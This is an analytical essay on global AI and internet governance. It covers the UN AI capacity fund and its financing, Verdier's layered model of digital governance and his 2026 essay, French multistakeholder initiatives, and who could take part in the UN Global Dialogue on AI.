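The EU objected to the Advisory Body's proposed AI fund while states were still negotiating the Compact. On 1 July 2024 its ambassador to the UN, Stavros Lambrinidis, told the other delegations that the EU and its members still did not understand the fund's "added-value". They thought it would divert scarce money from existing instruments (European Union, *EU Statement*, 2024). Lambrinidis spoke for France as a member state, but his statement is not evidence of Verdier's own view, and Verdier does not seem to have taken a public position on the fund.

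The Compact kept only a request for financing options. *Objective 5.9*, the UN's tracking page for it, lists only one milestone, for Guterres to submit a report. The page marks that milestone as completed, so the UN has met its target without anyone having to contribute money.

In that report, from July 2025, Guterres proposed an initial fund of $1 billion to $3 billion. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. The fund would concentrate on the lowest tier and bring some of those countries up to the next one within two to four years. Each would get a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. Guterres argued that this minimum would also let them take a meaningful part in international talks on AI. If he is right, including a government in those talks does little good unless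 it has some of these resources.

He suggested that governments and philanthropies could provide the core funding, and that technology platforms could donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion in a year at the higher rate, the platforms would need to apply it to $6 trillion of transactions. His precedent was a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That is less than his upper figure for the AI fund, and it took almost two decades. The platforms could also stop donating at any time.

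The French edition, the United Nations' *Formules novatrices de financement volontaire aux fins du renforcement des capacités* (2025), describes other options. Creditors could cancel a country's debt if it invested an equivalent amount in AI capacity. Donors could also back "AI development bonds", modelled on a scheme for vaccines. In that scheme, governments make legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells investors bonds backed by these pledges, so that the money is available at once. AI development bonds would still depend on donors making such pledges.

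In February 2026 Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). The fund was still a proposal in Barbados nine months later, allAfrica reported. No pledges or payments seem to have been announced by then, though some may exist.

The best argument for a fund is that nobody else is likely to pay for the poorest countries. Private investors expect too little return there. Existing UN funds have limited expertise in AI and don't always pay governments directly. The United Nations report mentions a $60 billion fund announced for Africa, but notes that several such announcements came without clear sources of money. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, recent announcements might still leave out 48 vulnerable states elsewhere. The Scientific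 Panel cites a projection that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026, so the fund's $3 billion would equal less than two days of their spending. The panel suggested only that the fund "may help".

But the EU's objection has become stronger since 2024. In January 2026 Guterres warned that the UN itself risked "imminent financial collapse". *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) describes a sharp fall in development aid at the same time. If donors paid for an AI fund out of shrinking aid budgets, they might well take the money from clinics or power lines, which poor countries also need if AI is to be of any use to them. Guterres acknowledged the related risks of duplicated administration and competition between funds. He proposed limiting the fund's lifetime, giving recipients a place on its steering committee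 and having independent experts assess projects, which are sensible safeguards but don't provide new money.

A fund for the lowest tier would be worth having if technology companies or new donors paid for it. Without them, the cheaper parts of Guterres's plan are more realistic: a platform where existing donors coordinate their projects, gifts of computing time and training, and a network of national AI centres. Fourteen countries had nominated institutions for the network by the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. They included India, China, Brazil, Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal, and Slovakia was the only EU member.

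## Governments alone or governments with everyone else

On 5 December 2022, before states began negotiating the Compact's text, Verdier gave his view on who should govern the digital world, speaking as ambassador at the French edition of the Internet Governance Forum. Renaissance Numérique's *The future of digital technologies governance* (2022) summarises the session.

The usual definition of internet governance comes from a UN summit in Tunis in 2005. Under it, governments, companies, civil society and the technical community (the engineers and organisations that keep the internet running) develop shared principles, rules and procedures "in their respective roles". The definition leaves open how much weight each role carries, and states have argued about that ever since.

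### Verdier's three layers

Verdier thought public debate mixed up different problems, so he divided digital technology into three layers:

- The technical layer is the cables and other infrastructure that connect people to the internet.
- The logical layer is the protocols, the common rules by which computers exchange data. The best known are TCP/IP.
- The application layer is what people use, such as the web, email and social networks.

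He said each layer has its own problems, so the right forum, the actors with a legitimate say and the relevant rules may differ from layer to layer. As an axiom, he proposed dealing with the problems of the high layers "in the high layers" as much as possible, instead of always looking for solutions further down. Governments that ignored this would write rules that fit poorly and could upset arrangements that had been stable for decades.

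Hate speech posted on a social network, an example that is not Verdier's own, is in the application layer. The company that runs the network knows which account published it, decides how many people see it and can remove it. A regulator can therefore hold that company responsible, as the EU's Digital Services Act does. The act had come into force three weeks before Verdier spoke.

One layer down, TCP/IP carries small packets of data regardless of their content, and encryption usually hides that content from the networks. To stop hate speech there, engineers would have to redesign the protocols so that networks could identify senders or inspect their messages. Any government could then use the same power against journalists, and that power would extend to email and banking as well as social networks. In the bottom layer, a government can do little except cut everyone's connection.

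Verdier believed some states wanted this kind of control. He said Chinese and Russian actors were threatening TCP/IP with projects for more centralised and supervised networks, such as New IP. He asked the international community to separate the layers and build legitimate bodies to govern them, so that authoritarian countries could not take over.

The axiom does not cover every case. If a website exists to spread hatred and its owner ignores every order, a regulator may have to ask network operators to block it. Verdier's phrase "as much as possible" allows for such exceptions.

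Verdier did not oppose state power, and he wanted to give Europe's new digital laws time to work. He regretted that Europeans had so little presence in two bodies that run the internet's logical layer: the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates domain names and addresses. He wanted more European influence inside these bodies but warned against playing "sorcerer's apprentices" with a form of governance "which has been working for 50 years".

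Fifty years is about right for the technology, but the institutions are younger. The IETF dates from 1986 and ICANN from 1998. ICANN worked under a contract with the US government until 2016, which helps explain why some other governments never saw the arrangement as neutral.

Verdier did not say in 2022 where AI fits into the layers. Komaitis (2026) connects the two in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*. He was responding to a call by more than 30 mostly European countries for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models before release, and for states to explore a new international institution. Komaitis considers the testing essential but has doubts about the institution. Because governments risk depending on AI companies for the evidence they need to regulate them, he would first build technical expertise in many places and connect it, as the internet's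 various bodies did.

The comparison has a weakness, because AI developers don't face the pressure to cooperate that network operators did. Mirjam Kühne chairs RIPE, a forum of network operators. In Digital Watch's *Opening plenary* (2024), she says that when it began, the operators were mostly competitors but had to coordinate for their networks to connect. An AI company can release a model without agreeing on anything with its rivals. An internet-style network for AI would therefore need some other reason for companies to cooperate, most likely law.

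### The 2026 essay

After leaving his post, Verdier returned to the question in *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* (Verdier, 2026), an essay for the Open Government Partnership, which is an alliance of governments and civil society organisations. The Partnership's *Human Interest* page dates the essay to 22 June 2026, two weeks before the Global Dialogue first met.

Verdier complains that a handful of companies, investors and researchers are driving the AI revolution. He writes that governments have agreed on broad principles but have done "almost nothing to alter Silicon Valley's trajectory". He also thinks discussions of AI safety have often focused on unknown existential risks while present harms go unaddressed. He calls Europe's efforts to regulate commendable but says they miss the essential point, that the revolution must be democratic.

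In the essay's only sentence on the UN agreement, Verdier writes that the Compact "has laid the groundwork". He adds that AI still has no structured international governance, and that there is no single global framework to guarantee that it serves human dignity, social justice and democratic balance. He clearly approves of the Compact. But he does not mention the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, which states had created ten months earlier, so the essay does not show what he expected from either body.

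Verdier names three "democratic accidents". In Australia, the Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. In Britain, an algorithm marked down school-leavers whose exams the pandemic had cancelled. In the Netherlands, a fraud detection system led officials to accuse innocent families. Governments ran all three systems, so these cases have little to do with Silicon Valley. They better support another part of his argument, that governments can do the harm themselves and so should not be the only ones making the rules.

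He also sees a tension within democracy that AI makes worse. Digital tools let citizens check claims and make proposals directly, but weaken parties, trade unions, the media and public administrations. Without these intermediaries, he argues, nobody can take responsibility or answer for decisions.

Verdier wants close and continuing dialogue among governments, civil society, researchers and businesses, with a voice for the people AI affects. He cites the Dominican Republic, which is writing a code of AI ethics with civil society organisations and technologists; Colombia, where civil society and academics are drafting a bill; and Nigeria, which has promised an inclusive framework for digital governance. He considers the next two years decisive because governments are now choosing suppliers and setting up institutions, and changing course later will be much harder.

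All three examples are national, and in each country a government can turn the result of the dialogue into law. No equivalent authority exists internationally. Verdier does not say who should decide when companies and citizens disagree, or what would make a company follow the outcome. He does write that principles are not enough without infrastructure, institutions and concrete cooperation, and he points to four French-backed initiatives that he thinks reflect the same belief.

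### The French models

The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace dates from November 2018, a month before Verdier became ambassador. It lists nine principles, such as protecting elections and the core of the internet from attack. About 80 states and several hundred companies have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not, and the United States did so only in 2021.

France and New Zealand launched the Christchurch Call in 2019, after a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques live on Facebook. Governments and platforms promised to remove terrorist and violent extremist content. The large platforms then turned their joint counter-terrorism forum into an independent organisation and agreed on procedures for livestreamed attacks. A related project studies how recommendation algorithms affect users. OpenMined's *Reflections on the 2025 AI Action Summit* describes the non-profit's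 work on algorithmic transparency for that project. The Paris Peace Forum chose this work as one of 50 projects to present at the summit.

The Global Partnership on AI began in 2020 with 15 members. It brought government officials together with working groups of outside experts, who produced reports and pilot projects. In 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI. The most recent initiative, the Pall Mall Process of 2024, is a French-British effort to control the trade in commercial hacking tools, including spyware. In 2025 it led to a voluntary code of practice for states, which more than 20 governments supported.

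None of the four is a UN process or can compel anyone. The Christchurch Call probably changed company behaviour the most. It had a narrow aim, and the companies that signed could act on their own services, in the application layer where the problem was. The Paris Call is closer to the broad principles that Verdier now finds insufficient. The Paris working group he co-chaired, which also included states, companies and civil society, produced a map of issues but no commitments.

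### The case for governments

Some states want governments to make the decisions. At the opening of the 2024 summit that adopted the Compact, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact for the Future stressing that the UN must not interfere in countries' domestic affairs, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). Belarus and North Korea were among the sponsors, and a large majority of states voted not to consider it. More than ten states had already objected to drafts of the Compact. *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*, from the US think tank CEPA, treats Argentina's decision to dissociate itself from the agreement as a sign of wider unease in the Global South about global frameworks that limit national autonomy. CEPA also argues that Russia's talk of sovereignty is a cover for censorship and surveillance.

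That may be true of Russia, but the case for governments does not depend on Russia's motives. Elected governments answer to voters, unlike companies and engineering bodies. Governments can also tax and legislate, and each has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its wealth.

Tawfik Jelassi, an assistant director-general of UNESCO, made a milder version of this case at Verdier's own session in 2022. He wanted a dialogue that was multilateral as well as multistakeholder, so that it would take account of all countries, not only Western ones. A multistakeholder forum is open to everyone in principle, but people still need money, time and expertise to take part. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting*, states acknowledged that governments and other participants from many developing countries face financial, technical and institutional barriers in digital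 governance.

Large companies can afford to attend every meeting. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) warn that small states may end up negotiating with firms whose technical advantages bring political influence. They still want companies to take part, because companies control most of the advanced models, data and computing power. They propose making companies transparently accountable to all member states and setting explicit targets for balanced participation.

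Verdier mainly fears the power of a few companies, so including them in the dialogue is a serious problem for him. It gives them another place to exercise that power, and his essay offers no rule to prevent this. But leaving them out would not make them weaker, and they could still lobby governments in private.

Some civil society groups want a much larger role for non-governmental groups than Verdier does. In a statement to the Compact's negotiators, the Center for Democracy & Technology said that states should join internet bodies "as stakeholders" and that other groups needed more seats at the UN. It hoped that multistakeholder governance would eclipse multilateral governance, but accepted that states must step in where the market fails to connect people to the internet.

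### What the Compact says about the internet

While states were drafting the Compact, the technical community feared that governments would push it aside. The Digital Cooperation Forum that Guterres wanted could have competed with the Internet Governance Forum. He and his technology envoy had also described the technical community as part of civil society. If states had accepted this, the engineers who run the internet might have had to share one place in the talks with campaign groups.

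The first full draft removed most of these worries. ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024) noted with approval that the draft contained no Digital Cooperation Forum, treated the technical community as a separate stakeholder and supported the Internet Governance Forum.

States kept changing the passage on internet governance. In the July draft that ICANN quoted, internet governance "must remain global in nature". In the Compact's final text, it must "continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". States also added a reference to the summits in Geneva and Tunis, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". That term dates from 2005 and means giving governments an equal role in public policy on the internet, but not in its daily technical management. The final text therefore gave supporters of both models wording they could use later.

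The Compact's structure also fits Verdier's axiom quite well. It covers hate speech and internet governance in separate passages. States ask social media platforms for reporting systems and for data that researchers can study. They do not ask engineers to change the protocols, and they promise to refrain from internet shutdowns. Nothing shows that Verdier was responsible for this structure.

In *Key Takeaways from the U.N. Global Digital Compact Process*, ICANN's Markovski (2024) welcomed the final wording but complained that governments had negotiated five revisions behind closed doors. He said experts' comments were lost because nobody recorded the consultations or took notes. He blamed the General Assembly's rules more than the diplomats who led the talks. ICANN was defending its own role, but Izaan Khan, who spoke for young people at a European internet governance meeting in June 2024,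 also called the consultation opaque and said it lacked genuine dialogue.

On AI, the Compact gives governments a stronger position. States call for a multistakeholder approach, but they promise "full and equal representation" to countries and only "meaningful participation" to everyone else.

### Who could speak in Geneva

The UN (2026) advertised the first Global Dialogue as a meeting where all governments and stakeholders "sit at the same table". This was largely fair for the discussions themselves. The organisers planned for one government representative and one stakeholder to co-chair each thematic session, according to CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* adds that the chairs would also help design the event. People who could not travel to Geneva could contribute in writing, and organisations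 and individuals sent more than 1,500 submissions during the preparations (IT-Online, 2026).

Non-governmental participants still needed accreditation, and nobody could attend purely as an individual, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* (2026). This is awkward for the digital commons that Verdier admires, since many of their volunteer maintainers have no organisation to represent. The UN General Assembly left travel costs for participants from developing countries to voluntary donors. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* rates the Dialogue only "partly open" to civil society and warns that admission to one meeting does not guarantee admission to the next.

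Other participants could speak, but the two ambassadors who chaired the whole meeting chose its main topics and wrote the summary, so the others had to persuade them. Civil society groups tried to persuade them in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, which praised the ambassadors' work and listed points the groups wanted in the summary. Governments had no vote on the summary either, but Global Partners Digital points out that a text nobody negotiated carries less political weight.

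The intergovernmental consultations after the second meeting will give governments a clear advantage. Companies and civil society groups that want to influence the result will first need to persuade national delegations.
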